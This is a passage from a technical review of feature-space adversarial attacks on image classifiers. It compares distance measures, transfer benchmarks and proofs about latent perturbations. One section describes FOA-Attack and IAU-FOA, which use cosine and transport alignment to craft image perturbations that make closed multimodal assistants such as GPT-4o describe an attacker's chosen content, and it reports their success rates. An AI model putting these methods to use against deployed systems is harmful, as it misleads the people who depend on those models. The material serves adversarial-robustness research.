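$$d_{\mathrm{MAE}}=\frac1N\sum_i|z'_i-z_i|, \qquad d_2=\|z'-z\|_2=\sqrt{\sum_i (z'_i-z_i)^2}$$

Their gradients with respect to $z'$ are

$$\nabla d_{\mathrm{MAE}}=\frac1N\,\mathrm{sign}(z'-z), \qquad \nabla d_2=\frac{z'-z}{\|z'-z\|_2}$$

Mean absolute error (MAE) gives the same weight to every feature that has moved, however little. Euclidean distance weights each feature by how far it has already moved, so the attack pushes harder on features that moved further early on. Suppose one perturbation changes two features by (2, 2) and another changes them by (3, 0). MAE is larger for the first (2 versus 1.5), while Euclidean distance is larger for the second (3 versus 2.83).

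An attacker who doesn't know which features the victim relies on has some reason to prefer MAE, since it spreads the disruption across features. Euclidean distance makes more sense if a few very large changes are enough to disrupt the later layers. MAE has a drawback at the start of an attack, when a feature that the random noise has barely changed influences the gradient as much as one it has changed a lot. Naseer and colleagues define SSP to allow several distances, including cosine and transport distances, but they chose MAE and gave no results for the alternatives.

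### Cosine distance

Cosine distance depends only on the angle $\theta$ between the two feature vectors:

$$d_{\cos}=1-\cos\theta=1-\frac{z\cdot z'}{\|z\|\,\|z'\|}, \qquad \nabla d_{\cos}=-\frac{1}{\|z'\|}\left(\frac{z}{\|z\|}-\cos\theta\,\frac{z'}{\|z'\|}\right)$$

The gradient is always perpendicular to $z'$, so the distance grows when the features turn away from their original direction but does not change when they only get larger or smaller.

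One perturbation might move a clean feature vector from (3, 4) to (6, 8), and another might move it to (4, 3). The vector (6, 8) is twice as long as the original but points the same way, so its cosine distance from the original is zero. The vector (4, 3) has the same length as the original, 5, and the cosine of the angle between them is $(3\cdot4+4\cdot3)/(5\cdot5)=0.96$, so its cosine distance is 0.04.

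| Distance from (3, 4) | to (6, 8) | to (4, 3) |
|---|---|---|
| Mean absolute error | 3.5 | 1 |
| Euclidean | 5 | 1.41 |
| Cosine | 0 | 0.04 |

Euclidean distance and cosine distance rank the two perturbations in opposite order. Which order is better for the attacker depends on the layers that follow. If those layers are linear layers and ReLUs (units that set negative values to zero) with no bias terms, doubling every feature, as the move to (6, 8) does, doubles every class score and leaves the prediction unchanged. Real networks have biases, so rescaling can change a prediction, but it is probably an inefficient way to do so.

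This argument is strongest near the output, where little more than a linear map remains, so cosine distance is easiest to justify there. The main limitation of cosine distance is that it levels off. If the features keep moving in one direction, their angle to the original changes less and less, and after a ReLU the distance cannot exceed 1. Yet when Li and colleagues lengthened feature changes without changing their direction, the loss kept rising on both the source and victim models. Like MAE and Euclidean distance, cosine distance needs a random start.

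### Projection on a guide direction

ILA's objective is the length of the feature change measured along a guide $v$:

$$p=\frac{(z'-z)\cdot v}{\|v\|}, \qquad \nabla p=\frac{v}{\|v\|}$$

This is a score rather than a distance because it can be negative. With the guide (1, −1), the move from (3, 4) to (4, 3) scores 1.41 and the move from (3, 4) to (6, 8) scores −0.71, even though the second move is much longer.

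With the distances above, the feature weights depend on the current perturbation, so chance changes early in the attack can reinforce themselves. Projection avoids this by keeping the weights fixed throughout the attack, but its result depends on the quality of the guide. It is the natural choice when the attacker already has an adversarial example that transfers reasonably well. Moving perpendicular to the guide doesn't change the score, so the objective doesn't prevent ILA from drifting away from the guide.

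### Optimal transport between batches

The measures above compare an image's features with those of its own clean version. Optimal transport compares two whole sets. Zhang and Wang take a batch of $n$ clean images and the $n$ perturbed versions, and compute the lowest cost of turning one set of features into the other. With equal weight on every image, this is

$$D=\min_{T}\sum_{i,j}T_{ij}\,c_{ij} \quad\text{subject to}\quad \sum_jT_{ij}=\frac1n,\;\; \sum_iT_{ij}=\frac1n,\;\; T_{ij}\ge0$$

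Here $c_{ij}$ is the cosine distance between clean image $i$ and perturbed image $j$, and the plan $T$ specifies how much of clean image $i$'s weight goes to perturbed image $j$. Zhang and Wang prefer this optimal transport distance to the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a common measure of difference between distributions, because the divergence gives no useful gradient when the two sets of points do not overlap.

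Suppose a batch has two images with features (1, 0) and (0, 1), and the attack makes them exchange features. Each image's feature vector turns by a right angle, so the mean one-to-one cosine distance is 1. But the transport distance is 0, because the perturbed set contains the same two points as the clean set, and the optimal plan matches each clean image with the perturbed version of the other.

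The exact transport distance $D$ never exceeds the mean feature distance between each clean image and its own perturbed version, because that pairing is one of the allowed transport plans and $D$ is the minimum over all of them. An attack that maximises $D$ therefore gains nothing by shuffling features among positions that clean images already occupied. It has to move the set as a whole to new positions.

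This restriction makes more sense for producing training data, which was Zhang and Wang's aim, than for causing errors, because it helps to preserve the relations between images. An attacker who only wants errors has no reason to avoid exchanging the features of a cat image and a dog image, since the exchange fools the classifier on both.

While the plan stays fixed, the gradient for perturbed image $j$ is $\sum_i T_{ij}\nabla c_{ij}$. The attack pushes the image away from the clean images the plan matches it with, which may not include its own original. If the perturbations are small compared with the spacing between images, each perturbed image stays closest to its own original and $D$ equals the mean cosine distance. Transport therefore changes the distance only where features lie close together. Zhang and Wang compute $D$ at the input to the softmax, the step that turns class scores into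 probabilities, where images of the same class are probably close together.

### Approximating transport with the Sinkhorn algorithm

When all items in a batch have equal weight, exact minimisation over $T$ is a problem of assigning $n$ items to $n$ places, which standard algorithms can solve. Zhang and Wang's description of it as intractable in general is therefore too strong for this case. But the attack needs a new plan at every step, and an approximate plan that is fast to compute is often good enough.

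The Sinkhorn algorithm adds a reward for spreading weight over many pairs. It minimises $\sum T_{ij}c_{ij}-\lambda H(T)$, where $H(T)=-\sum T_{ij}\log T_{ij}$ is the entropy of the plan. The solution has the form $T_{ij}=a_iK_{ij}b_j$, and the algorithm finds it as follows:

1. Turn each cost into an affinity, $K_{ij}=e^{-c_{ij}/\lambda}$, so that cheap pairs get values near 1 and expensive pairs get values near 0.
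2. Start with every $b_j=1$.
3. Set $a_i=\frac{1/n}{\sum_jK_{ij}b_j}$, which makes every row of the plan sum to $1/n$.
4. Set $b_j=\frac{1/n}{\sum_iK_{ij}a_i}$, which does the same for the columns but disturbs the rows slightly.
5. Repeat steps 3 and 4 until rows and columns are both close to $1/n$, then add up $T_{ij}c_{ij}$.

In the exchange example, matching an image with its own perturbed version has a cost of 1, and matching it with the other perturbed image has a cost of 0. With $\lambda=0.1$, the algorithm puts a share of 0.00005 on the pairs with cost 1, so the computed distance is 0.00005 instead of 0. With $\lambda=1$ the distance is 0.27, and as $\lambda$ grows it approaches 0.5, the cost of matching each image equally with both perturbed images.

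The approximate transport distance can exceed the one-to-one distance, which exact transport never does. If the attack has changed nothing, the one-to-one distance is 0, but Sinkhorn with $\lambda=1$ still gives 0.27 for these two images. A small $\lambda$ makes this error negligible unless several images are nearly the same distance apart. Zhang and Wang used $\lambda=0.01$, on costs that range from 0 to 2. They also tried a different solver, IPOT. On CIFAR-10, networks trained with Sinkhorn were 0.5 to 3.7 percentage points more accurate under attack than those trained with IPOT.

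### Channels with large activations

Signed steps make the overall scale of the features irrelevant, but they don't correct for differences in scale between channels. If one channel's activations are around 100 and another's are around 1, raising the first by 5% adds 5 to the feature change, while doubling the second adds only 1. An attack on Euclidean distance or MAE will therefore concentrate on the first channel, even if the later layers respond far more to the second.

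The size of an activation is also partly arbitrary. In a ReLU network, multiplying a channel's activations by a hundred and dividing the next layer's weights for that channel by a hundred leaves the network's output unchanged for every image. However, it would change an attack that uses an unnormalised distance.

Dividing the distance by the length of the clean feature vector does not help an attack on a single layer, because the divisor is a constant. The division matters only when the attacker adds the distance to another term, as in the Feature Distribution Attack. Cosine distance removes the overall scale, but channels with large values still dominate it. Moving from (1, 1) to (1, 2) gives a cosine distance of 0.05, but moving from (100, 1) to (100, 2) gives 0.00005, although the second channel doubles in both cases.

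Dividing each channel by its standard deviation over many images would largely remove the imbalance, but it may not improve transfer. When Huang and colleagues attacked single channels in 2018, the channels that varied most gave the most transferable images, and an unnormalised distance already gives those channels more weight. Standardising would also amplify channels that rarely respond.

### LPIPS

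LPIPS, which stands for learned perceptual image patch similarity, combines normalised features from several layers. Richard Zhang and colleagues introduced it in 2018, in the same study of deep features and human judgement that guided Naseer and colleagues' choice of source networks. At each position $p$ in layer $l$, LPIPS divides the vector of channel activations by its length, giving $\hat z^l_p$ for the clean image and $\hat z'^l_p$ for the perturbed one. It then computes

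$$d_{\mathrm{LPIPS}}=\sum_l\frac{1}{H_lW_l}\sum_p\big\|w_l\odot(\hat z'^l_p-\hat z^l_p)\big\|_2^2$$

The layer has $H_l\times W_l$ positions, and $w_l$ contains one weight per channel. Richard Zhang and colleagues fitted the weights to people's judgements about which of two distorted patches looked more like the original.

If all the weights are 1, each position contributes twice the cosine distance between its two channel vectors. The move from (3, 4) to (6, 8) contributes 0, and the move to (4, 3) contributes 0.08. Following the gradient of LPIPS therefore tends to turn the channel vectors at many positions and in several layers together, especially in the channels that best predicted human judgement. Because of the normalisation, a position with weak activations can count as much as one with strong activations.

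An attacker can maximise the LPIPS distance while keeping the pixel changes within a limit. More often, the attacker limits the LPIPS distance instead and can change the pixels freely within that limit. Perceptual adversarial training relies on attacks of this second kind, which assume that a small LPIPS distance means a barely visible change and a large one means a visible change. *Attacking Perceptual Similarity Metrics* (2023) questions this assumption, because a defence built on LPIPS can't be more trustworthy than LPIPS itself.

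*R-LPIPS* (2023) provides evidence that the assumption fails. PGD with a budget of 8/255 reduced LPIPS's agreement with human judgements. A second attack, OPT, found images that differed from the original by at most 0.05 per pixel, or about 13/255, but had a large LPIPS distance from it. OPT is in effect a feature-space attack with LPIPS as its distance, and its success suggests that attackers can use LPIPS effectively for this purpose. The same result counts against using LPIPS as a budget, because an LPIPS limit would forbid some changes that people can hardly see. OPT does not test whether such a limit would also permit plainly visible changes.

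Newer networks have the same weakness. In *LipSim*, Ghazanfari, Araujo and colleagues (2023) successfully attacked perceptual metrics built on several vision transformers, which process an image as a sequence of patches. They propose a network whose output can never move farther than its input in Euclidean distance. This guarantees that the metric stays stable for every perturbation within a certain Euclidean radius. The guarantee is hard to compare with a per-pixel budget. Changing every value of a 224 by 224 colour image by 8/255 moves the image a Euclidean distance of about 12, so the guaranteed radius would have to be that large to cover the whole budget.

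### Which distance makes the best attack?

Few published results come close to a controlled comparison of distances. Such a comparison would keep the source network, layer, perturbation budget and number of steps fixed, change only the distance, and count the errors on other networks.

Huang and colleagues compared ILA's projection with its two-term version, which rewards length and direction separately. They built both sets of images on a ResNet-18 for CIFAR-10, using the best settings for each objective. The two-term version consistently reduced the victim models' accuracy more than the projection did, but only by about one percentage point. Accuracy was 26.6% instead of 27.7% on DenseNet-121, 34.7% instead of 35.8% on GoogLeNet and 26.3% instead of 27.5% on SENet-18. The differences between layers in their earlier experiments were much larger, so an attacker with limited time should probably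 tune the layer first.

Naseer and colleagues compared SSP with the feature scattering attack at a budget of 16/255 and found SSP much stronger. Inception v3 still classified 60.4% of the feature scattering images correctly but only 5.3% of the SSP images. On an adversarially trained Inception-ResNet v2, the figures were 88.6% and 58.0%. But SSP applied MAE to a middle layer of VGG-16, while feature scattering applied transport with a cosine cost just before the softmax. The difference in layers alone could explain the gap in accuracy, so the comparison is not evidence that MAE is a better distance than transport.

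Zhang and Wang changed the matching rule while keeping the rest of their method fixed, but they measured the accuracy of the networks they trained rather than how well the images transferred. So neither they nor Naseer and colleagues tested which of MAE, Euclidean distance and cosine distance gives the best transfer at the same layer.

### Cosine and transport in attacks on multimodal models

Recent attacks also use cosine distance and transport together, but they minimise the distance instead of maximising it, so that an image's features resemble those of a chosen target image. They attack multimodal large language models, which answer questions about images. *Adversarial Attacks against Closed-Source MLLMs via Feature Optimal Alignment* (Jia, Gao and colleagues, 2025) presents one such method, FOA-Attack. Its source models are three versions of CLIP, an image encoder trained to match pictures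 with text.

For each source model, FOA-Attack adds two terms. The first is the cosine distance between two vectors, each summarising a whole image. The second compares local features. The encoder produces one vector per image patch, a clustering algorithm reduces these to a few cluster centres, and Sinkhorn with $\lambda=0.1$ computes the transport cost between the two images' centres. Transport therefore matches parts of one image with parts of another, instead of matching images across a batch. Its flexibility is useful here because a dog on the left of one picture may correspond to a dog on the right of the other.

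With a budget of 16/255 and 1,000 images, FOA-Attack made GPT-4o describe the target's subject in 75.1% of cases, compared with 60.3% for M-Attack, the strongest earlier method tested. On Claude 3.5 the rates were 11.9% and 6.0%. Jia and colleagues then removed parts of the method in a smaller test on 100 images:

| Version | GPT-4o | Claude 3.5 |
|---|---|---|
| M-Attack | 73% | 10% |
| FOA-Attack | 81% | 16% |
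| FOA-Attack without the cosine term | 78% | 14% |
| FOA-Attack without the transport term | 76% | 12% |
| FOA-Attack with three cluster centres only | 76% | 12% |

Removing the transport term hurts performance slightly more than removing the cosine term, by only two images in a hundred. It also discards all the information about patches, so the test cannot show whether transport is better than a simpler way of comparing patches.

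Some of the benefit in the last row may also come from retrying failed attacks rather than from transport. FOA-Attack normally starts with three cluster centres and increases the number to five if the attack fails. With only three centres, it did no better than the version with no transport term. It did better only when it could try again with five, which increased the running time from 113 to 217 minutes.

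### When transport forces bad matches

A transport plan must send all of each cluster's weight somewhere, even if nothing in the other image resembles that cluster. In *Visual-Invariance-Augmented Feature Optimal Alignment for Transferable Adversarial Attacks against Closed-Source MLLMs*, Jia, Qin and colleagues (2026) argue that this can mislead the attack. A background patch with no counterpart in the target still gets matched with something, and the gradient then increases a resemblance that may exist only in the source model.

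Their method, IAU-FOA, replaces the strict constraint with a penalty. It rates each cluster of the attacked image by its highest cosine similarity to any target cluster, divided by the average of these highest similarities. A cluster with a low rating may send less than its full weight. The Sinkhorn algorithm implements this by raising the row factor $a_i$ to the power $\rho_i/(\rho_i+\lambda)$, where $\rho_i$ is 0.2 times the cluster's rating and $\lambda=0.1$. The power is 2/3 for a cluster with an average rating and 1/2 for one with half that rating. A power of 1 would restore the strict constraint. The method then rescales the plan to a total weight of 1, so relaxing the constraint shifts influence towards well-matched clusters without weakening the transport term as a whole.

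IAU-FOA outperformed earlier attacks on both open and closed models. Besides using a new transport rule, it brightens, darkens and recolours the image during the attack, uses five source models instead of three, and changes how it weights them, so its overall success does not show how much the new rule contributed.

Jia and colleagues also prove that, under three assumptions, a small enough ordinary gradient step with ordinary transport moves the image closer to the target on the victim model than one with uniform matching, which gives every pair of clusters equal weight. They assume that each cluster has one correct counterpart, that every wrong match has a transport cost at least $\Delta$ higher on the source model, and that gradients from correct matches align better with the victim's gradient than those from wrong matches.

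The proof bounds the weight that transport puts on wrong matches. With $K$ clusters, that weight is at most $\lambda\log K/\Delta$, while uniform matching puts $1-1/K$ on them. For IAU-FOA's ten clusters and $\lambda=0.1$, the theorem applies only if $\Delta$ is greater than about 0.26, which is a large gap to require in cosine distance between real image patches. The theorem also covers the strict form of transport, not the relaxed form that IAU-FOA introduces, and it compares transport with uniform matching, which is a weak baseline. It assumes much of the agreement between models that an experiment on transfer would need to establish.

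## Checking whether the examples transfer to other models

A large feature distortion in one network does not guarantee errors in others, so researchers have to measure an attack's transfer on the victim models themselves. Comparing two attacks is hard because the perturbation budget, source model and victim models can change the success rate as much as the attack does.

### Setting up a fair comparison

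A researcher who wants to know whether a feature-space attack transfers better than an output-loss attack can proceed as follows:

1. Choose the source model, victim models, images and perturbation budget in advance, and use the same ones for every attack.
2. Tune each attack, including its choice of layer, on victims and images that play no part in the final test.
3. Give every attack the same amount of computation, and include the best output-loss attacks available.
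4. Save the perturbed images as ordinary image files before testing them.
5. Test every victim on the clean images as well as the perturbed ones, and report each victim separately.

Adversarial examples transfer much more often when the perturbation budget is larger. In *Season*, Wang, Gao and Xu (2026) attacked eight victim models with examples made on a ResNet-50. MI-FGSM fooled them 65.8% of the time on average at a budget of 16/255 and 51.0% at 8/255. For DIM, an output-loss attack that randomly resizes and pads the image before each gradient computation, the figures were 79.6% and 66.0%. DIM at 8/255 therefore did about as well as MI-FGSM at 16/255, so comparing the two attacks at those budgets would hide DIM's advantage.

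Averages can overstate transfer when they include the source model. Wang, Gao and Xu also tried other sources, and DenseNet-121 had the highest average for MI-FGSM at 16/255, with 67.7%. But that average includes DenseNet-121 itself, which the attack presumably fools nearly every time. Without it, the average would be about 63%, lower than ResNet-50's.

The February 2026 benchmark by Wang and colleagues also includes the source model, a ResNet-50, in its averages. FGSM leads I-FGSM by only 2.6 percentage points on those averages (30.3% to 27.7%), but by 7 points when the source is left out.

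Attack success rates can also include images that the victim misclassifies even without an attack. Wang and colleagues report success rates of 39.7% for I-FGSM and 40.6% for MI-FGSM against an adversarially trained network in the benchmark, and most other attacks are within a few points of that. The most likely explanation is that this network misclassifies nearly 40% of the clean images and that these attacks cause almost no additional errors.

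Counting steps is a poor way to equalise computation between attacks. Many recent attacks average the gradient over several altered copies of the image at every step, so ten of their steps can take many times as much computation as ten steps of MI-FGSM. Wang and colleagues ask researchers to report how much computation each attack uses. They also recommend testing saved image files, because saving rounds pixel values to whole numbers, which slightly alters the perturbation.

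Small differences may also be due to chance. With 1,000 test images, a success rate near 50% has a standard error of about 1.6 percentage points, so a lead of one or two points on one victim model is weak evidence of a real difference.

Success rates from different papers are a weak basis for ranking attacks, because even tests with nearly the same settings can give very different results. Both *Season* and the benchmark ran ten steps of MI-FGSM from a ResNet-50 at 16/255. The attack fooled a vision transformer 29.3% of the time in *Season* but 14.5% in the benchmark. On MobileNet-v2, a small convolutional network, the rates were 76.7% and 53.4%. The step sizes and images differed, and the two ResNet-50s may have had different weights. Wang and colleagues note that the newer weights in torchvision, a widely used software library, were trained with stronger data augmentation and are more robust.

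### How SSP did in 2020

Naseer and colleagues compared SSP, which maximises the distortion of features at one VGG-16 layer, with several output-loss attacks. For the results below, they computed all the adversarial images on VGG-16 with a perturbation budget of 16/255. The table gives the percentage of images that each victim model still classified correctly, so lower numbers mean a stronger attack.

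| Victim | No attack | MI-FGSM | DIM | SSP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inception v3 | 95.3 | 20.4 | 14.7 | 5.3 |
| Inception v4 | 97.7 | 19.7 | 16.6 | 5.9 |
| ResNet-152 | 96.1 | 25.2 | 21.0 | 16.5 |
| Inception-ResNet v2 | 100.0 | 26.8 | 21.5 | 14.1 |
| VGG-19 | 85.5 | 1.5 | 0.6 | 2.7 |
| Inception v3, adversarially trained | 95.1 | 43.0 | 35.8 | 25.9 |
| Inception v3, ensemble-adversarially trained | 93.9 | 42.0 | 31.8 | 40.2 |
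| Inception-ResNet v2, ensemble-adversarially trained | 97.8 | 62.0 | 53.7 | 58.0 |

SSP beat DIM on five of the eight victims, sometimes by a wide margin. DIM did slightly better on VGG-19, the victim most similar to the source, where every attack almost always succeeded. DIM also did better on the two networks trained with ensemble adversarial training, which takes some of its training examples from other, already trained models.

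It is a little surprising that the networks from ensemble adversarial training did not resist DIM better than SSP, since the examples used in that training come from output-loss attacks. This is a small reason not to assume that a feature-space attack will get past any defence built on output-loss examples.

SSP's advantage over DIM is clearer in top-5 accuracy, which counts an image as correct if the true class is among the victim's five highest-scoring classes. SSP left lower top-5 accuracy than DIM on all eight victims, with 11.0% against 38.8% on Inception v3. Combined with the top-1 figures, this means that the true class was still in the top five for about 28% of the errors DIM caused, compared with about 6% for SSP. Naseer and colleagues explain that output-loss attacks tend to move an image into a neighbouring class, while SSP ignores the decision boundary and pushes the image far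 from its starting point.

The result for Inception v3 probably overstates SSP's advantage somewhat. Naseer and colleagues chose the VGG layer by measuring how well SSP fooled Inception v3 on images from the same collection, while the other attacks ran with standard settings. However, they did not use the other victim models to choose the layer, and SSP's lead over DIM is just as large on one of those models, Inception v4.

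Using VGG-16 as the source doesn't seem to have weakened DIM. Inception v3 correctly classified 14.7% of DIM's images when the source was VGG-16 and 15.9% when it was ResNet-152. Running DIM for as many steps as SSP probably wouldn't have helped either, because DIM, like MI-FGSM, reached full strength within ten steps.

SSP was therefore a very strong attack for its time, at least against ordinary convolutional networks. The test didn't include transformers, and much stronger output-loss attacks have appeared since.

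### Whether distortion causes transfer

Naseer and colleagues justify SSP by claiming that feature distortion directly affects transfer. Their evidence, a comparison of I-FGSM with MI-FGSM, is only a correlation between two attacks. SSP's own results are better evidence, because SSP increases distortion on purpose and its images transfer well. But SSP also drops the label, stops at a middle layer, starts from random noise and runs for more steps. An experiment that isolated distortion would keep all of these fixed, cap the distortion at several levels, and check whether success against the victim models rose with the cap.

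A linear approximation suggests that the amount of distortion can't be the whole explanation. A small perturbation $\delta$ changes the source model's features by roughly $J\delta$, where $J$ holds the derivatives of the features with respect to the pixels. It changes the victim's margin (the true class's score minus the highest other score) by roughly $g\cdot\delta$, where $g$ is the gradient of that margin. SSP makes $J\delta$ long, but it lowers the victim's margin only if the perturbations that do this also make $g\cdot\delta$ negative.

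The two-pixel source network's features change by $(2\delta_1,\delta_2)$, while a hypothetical victim's margin falls by $0.2\delta_1+\delta_2$. With a pixel budget of 0.1, the perturbations $(0.1,0.1)$ and $(0.1,-0.1)$ distort the source network's features by the same amount, 0.224. But the first lowers the victim's margin by 0.12, while the second raises it by 0.08, making the victim more confident in the right answer.

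Real images have far more pixels, and a large change at a middle layer may destroy information about the class whichever way the features move. SSP's success suggests that perturbations that distort VGG's middle features often cause errors in other networks too. Its poor results with an ordinary ResNet-50 as the source suggest that how often this happens varies a lot between sources. Li and colleagues, who developed ILPD, found that it raised the victim's loss more than ILA did while changing the features less. Maximising distortion looks useful on a well-chosen layer, but "direct impact" is too strong a claim.

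### Where feature-space attacks stand in 2026

Wang and colleagues review more than a hundred transfer attacks and test them under common settings. For untargeted attacks, which aim to cause any error, they use 1,000 images from an ImageNet-compatible set, a budget of 16/255 and ten steps. Most attacks use ResNet-50 as the source model.

Most of the feature-space attacks are in the benchmark's "advanced objective functions" category. SSP is not in the benchmark, so the results for this category only cover related attacks. The table compares some of these related attacks with output-loss attacks from two other categories. The figures are attack success rates in percent, so higher means a stronger attack. ViT and Swin are vision transformers.

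| Attack | What it changes | VGG-16 | Inception v3 | ViT | Swin |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MI-FGSM | Gradient | 57.9 | 37.4 | 14.5 | 28.1 |
| MEF | Gradient | 95.3 | 91.4 | 68.4 | 88.3 |
| DIM | Input transformation | 71.0 | 57.1 | 27.5 | 45.3 |
| OPS | Input transformation | 98.8 | 98.7 | 90.6 | 96.3 |
| ILA | Objective | 68.7 | 33.4 | 12.8 | 32.1 |
| FIA | Objective | 71.2 | 40.2 | 12.6 | 33.1 |
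| DANAA | Objective | 86.3 | 69.9 | 23.4 | 51.6 |
| RPA | Objective | 85.8 | 76.3 | 35.9 | 62.1 |
| P2FA | Objective | 97.9 | 84.0 | 43.7 | 83.2 |
| BFA | Objective | 94.1 | 84.8 | 52.7 | 82.3 |

The older feature-space attacks have only a small and uneven advantage over MI-FGSM. ILA, which pushes the features along a guide direction, does better than MI-FGSM on VGG-16 but worse on Inception v3 and ViT. FIA, which weights features by their importance to the source model, beats MI-FGSM by 13 points on VGG-16 but does slightly worse on ViT. DIM, which makes a simple change to the input, matches FIA on VGG-16 and beats it by 17 points on Inception v3.

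Newer feature-space attacks do much better, mostly because they choose more carefully which features to disturb. RPA estimates the importance of each feature from copies of the image with patches of various sizes masked out. On Inception v3, its success rate is nearly twice FIA's. BFA uses the intermediate images of an ordinary iterative attack to separate features specific to the source model from those that other models probably share, and concentrates on the shared ones. P2FA perturbs important features several times and then converts the result back into pixel changes.

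Wang and colleagues conclude that some features matter more than others and that an attacker should look for the important ones that different models share. The gains from FIA to RPA and BFA are consistent with this, though these attacks differ in other ways too. Their conclusion also counts against the idea that the total amount of distortion is the main cause of transfer.

The best output-loss attacks are even stronger. MEF searches for perturbations that keep the loss high even when the image changes slightly in other ways, on the theory that such perturbations depend less on the details of one model. It beats BFA on all seven undefended victim models. OPS computes gradients over many transformations and random perturbations, and it beats both BFA and P2FA on all seven. In this benchmark, then, attacks on hidden features do not generally transfer better than attacks on the output.

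The benchmark gives each method the same number of steps but not the same amount of computation. OPS computes extra gradients at every step, which may explain much of its lead. A comparison with equal computation could reduce the gap or even reverse some of the rankings.

Wang and colleagues advise against comparing attacks across categories, since an attacker can combine them. For instance, BFA's objective could be applied to transformed copies of the image. This advice is sensible for building the strongest possible attack, but the claim that feature distortion transfers better than output loss is itself a comparison across categories. Testing it properly would require running both objectives with the same transformations and the same number of gradient computations.

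One plain distortion attack, LTP, did do well in the benchmark. It trains a network to generate perturbations that maximise the distance between clean and perturbed feature maps, which is essentially SSP's objective. It fooled VGG-16 99.8% of the time, Inception v3 98.8% and Swin 94.1%, but ViT only 53.5%. It did as well as OPS on VGG-16 and Inception v3.

LTP may be strong largely because its generator learns from many images. The generator has to find patterns that distort the features of many different pictures, so it has less opportunity to exploit the quirks of any one. LTP also needs a training phase that the other attacks in the table do not, which again makes it hard to compare the resources they use.

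### Comparisons with weak attacks

The benchmark also gives reason to doubt many published claims of progress. VMI-FGSM, an older attack that steadies the gradient by sampling points near the image, fooled Inception v3 57.3% of the time. Two later attacks, AI-FGTM and AdaMSI-FGM, fooled it only 33.0% and 39.7% of the time. Wang and colleagues blame unfair comparisons, in which researchers leave out strong existing attacks. They add that several papers on input transformations compared their methods with gradient-based attacks, which are often weaker.

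A feature-space attack can also look good because it was compared only with weaker attacks. In the benchmark, FIA beats MI-FGSM and ILA on Inception v3, but DIM does far better on the same model. A paper that tested only the first three would report FIA as an advance.

Some of the benchmark's summary figures also need care. For example, the published average for FIA is 38.6%, but its thirteen entries average 41.0%. The rates for individual victim models are safer to use.

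### Transformers as victims

Attacks computed on ResNet-50 transfer much less well to ViT than to convolutional networks. BFA's success rate falls from 94.1% on VGG-16 to 52.7% on ViT, and P2FA's falls from 97.9% to 43.7%. Output-loss attacks also transfer less well to ViT, though OPS largely avoids this drop.

ViT was unusually hard to fool for a transformer. BFA fooled Swin 82.3% of the time and Visformer 85.8%, about as often as it fooled Inception v3, while PiT was in between at 73.2%. Swin compares image patches mainly within local windows, and Visformer mixes convolutional layers with attention, so both are more like ResNet-50 than ViT is.

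Wang, Gao and Xu offer an explanation based on texture and shape. They measured how the energy of each network's input gradients divides between fine and coarse patterns. The ratio of fine to coarse was 1.75 for ResNet-50 and 0.88 for a ViT. An attack that follows ResNet-50's gradients therefore puts much of its perturbation into fine texture, to which a ViT is probably less sensitive.

If this is right, SSP could have the same weakness, since it gets its gradients from the early and middle layers of another convolutional network. The gap might be larger than for an output-loss attack, because those layers respond mostly to local patterns. We can't tell from SSP's 2020 test, because all eight victim models were convolutional.

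### When the attacker wants a particular wrong answer

Feature-space attacks can be good at causing errors but rarely produce the specific label the attacker chose. In the benchmark's targeted test, which allows 300 steps, BFA made Inception v3 give the attacker's label for only 3.5% of images, and ViT for 1.0%. ILPD's success rate on Inception v3 was 0.8%. BFA often failed even without transfer, reaching the target for only 24.8% of images on ResNet-50, the model used to make the examples.

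Attacks designed for specific targets do better, but using hidden features does not reliably help them. Wang and colleagues write that targeted attacks on intermediate features consistently beat attacks on the final scores. Their results do not bear this out:

| Attack | How it works | ResNet-50 (source) | Inception v3 | ViT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FFT | Strengthens target-class features at a middle layer | 97.3% | 6.3% | 1.9% |
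| Logit | Raises the target class's final score | 57.2% | 19.4% | 2.4% |
| CFM | Mixes in features from clean images | 99.1% | 46.9% | 21.6% |
| L2T | Learns which image transformations to apply | 100.0% | 79.4% | 41.5% |

Logit beats FFT on all seven undefended victim models, even though FFT is much more successful on the source model. CFM, the strongest of the hidden-layer methods, randomly mixes features from other images into those of the attacked image rather than making the distortion as large as possible. The mixing keeps the attack from relying too heavily on the source model's exact features. L2T, an input transformation designed for untargeted attacks, beats Logit, FFT and CFM.

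### Perturbations that exist only inside a network

To test whether a latent perturbation transfers, a researcher has to add the same vector to the corresponding layer of the victim model, because there is no perturbed image to use as input.

Gupta, Schaeffer and colleagues argue in *Understanding Adversarial Transfer* (2025) that latent perturbations will usually fail to transfer to other models. They call these perturbations "representation-space attacks", a term easily confused with "feature-space attacks" such as SSP.

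Their proof uses two networks that give identical outputs but represent images differently. The first network computes a score

$$f(x)=w\cdot\phi(x)$$

where $\phi(x)$ is a vector of $H$ features and $w$ holds their weights. The second network transforms the features by an invertible matrix $Q$ and adjusts its weights to compensate:

$$\tilde\phi(x)=Q^{-1}\phi(x), \qquad \tilde w=Q^\top w$$

The two changes cancel, since $\tilde w\cdot\tilde\phi(x)=w\cdot QQ^{-1}\phi(x)=f(x)$. For any image, both networks therefore give the same score, so any change to the pixels transfers perfectly.

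Adding a vector $\delta$ to the features has different effects on the two scores:

$$w\cdot(\phi(x)+\delta)=f(x)+w\cdot\delta, \qquad \tilde w\cdot(\tilde\phi(x)+\delta)=f(x)+w\cdot Q\delta$$

The effects are equal only if $w\cdot Q\delta=w\cdot\delta$. Gupta and colleagues give the stricter condition $w^\top Q=w^\top$, which is necessary only if *every* latent perturbation has to transfer.

Suppose, for example, that an image has features (2, 1) in the first network and that the weights are (1, 0), giving a score of 2. Let $Q$ be a quarter turn. The second network then represents the same image as (1, −2) and has weights (0, −1), so it also gives a score of 2. Adding (−1, 0) to the features lowers the first network's score to 1. Adding the same vector in the second network changes the features to (0, −2), but the score stays at 2.

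### How unlikely transfer is after a random rotation

Gupta and colleagues next let $Q$ be a random rotation, possibly combined with a reflection. If the attacker limits the Euclidean length of $\delta$, the vector that changes the first network's score most is parallel to $w$. The transfer ratio $R$ is the change this vector causes in the second network's score, divided by the change it causes in the first's:

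$$R=\frac{w\cdot Qw}{\|w\|^2}$$

This is the cosine of the angle between $w$ and a randomly rotated copy of it. In a space with many dimensions, two random directions are almost always nearly perpendicular, so $R$ is usually close to 0. Its average is exactly 0 and its variance is $1/H$. The average of its absolute size and the probability of a large value satisfy

$$\mathbb{E}|R|\approx\sqrt{\frac{2}{\pi H}}, \qquad \Pr(|R|\ge t)\le 2\exp\!\Big(-\frac{(H-1)t^2}{2}\Big)$$

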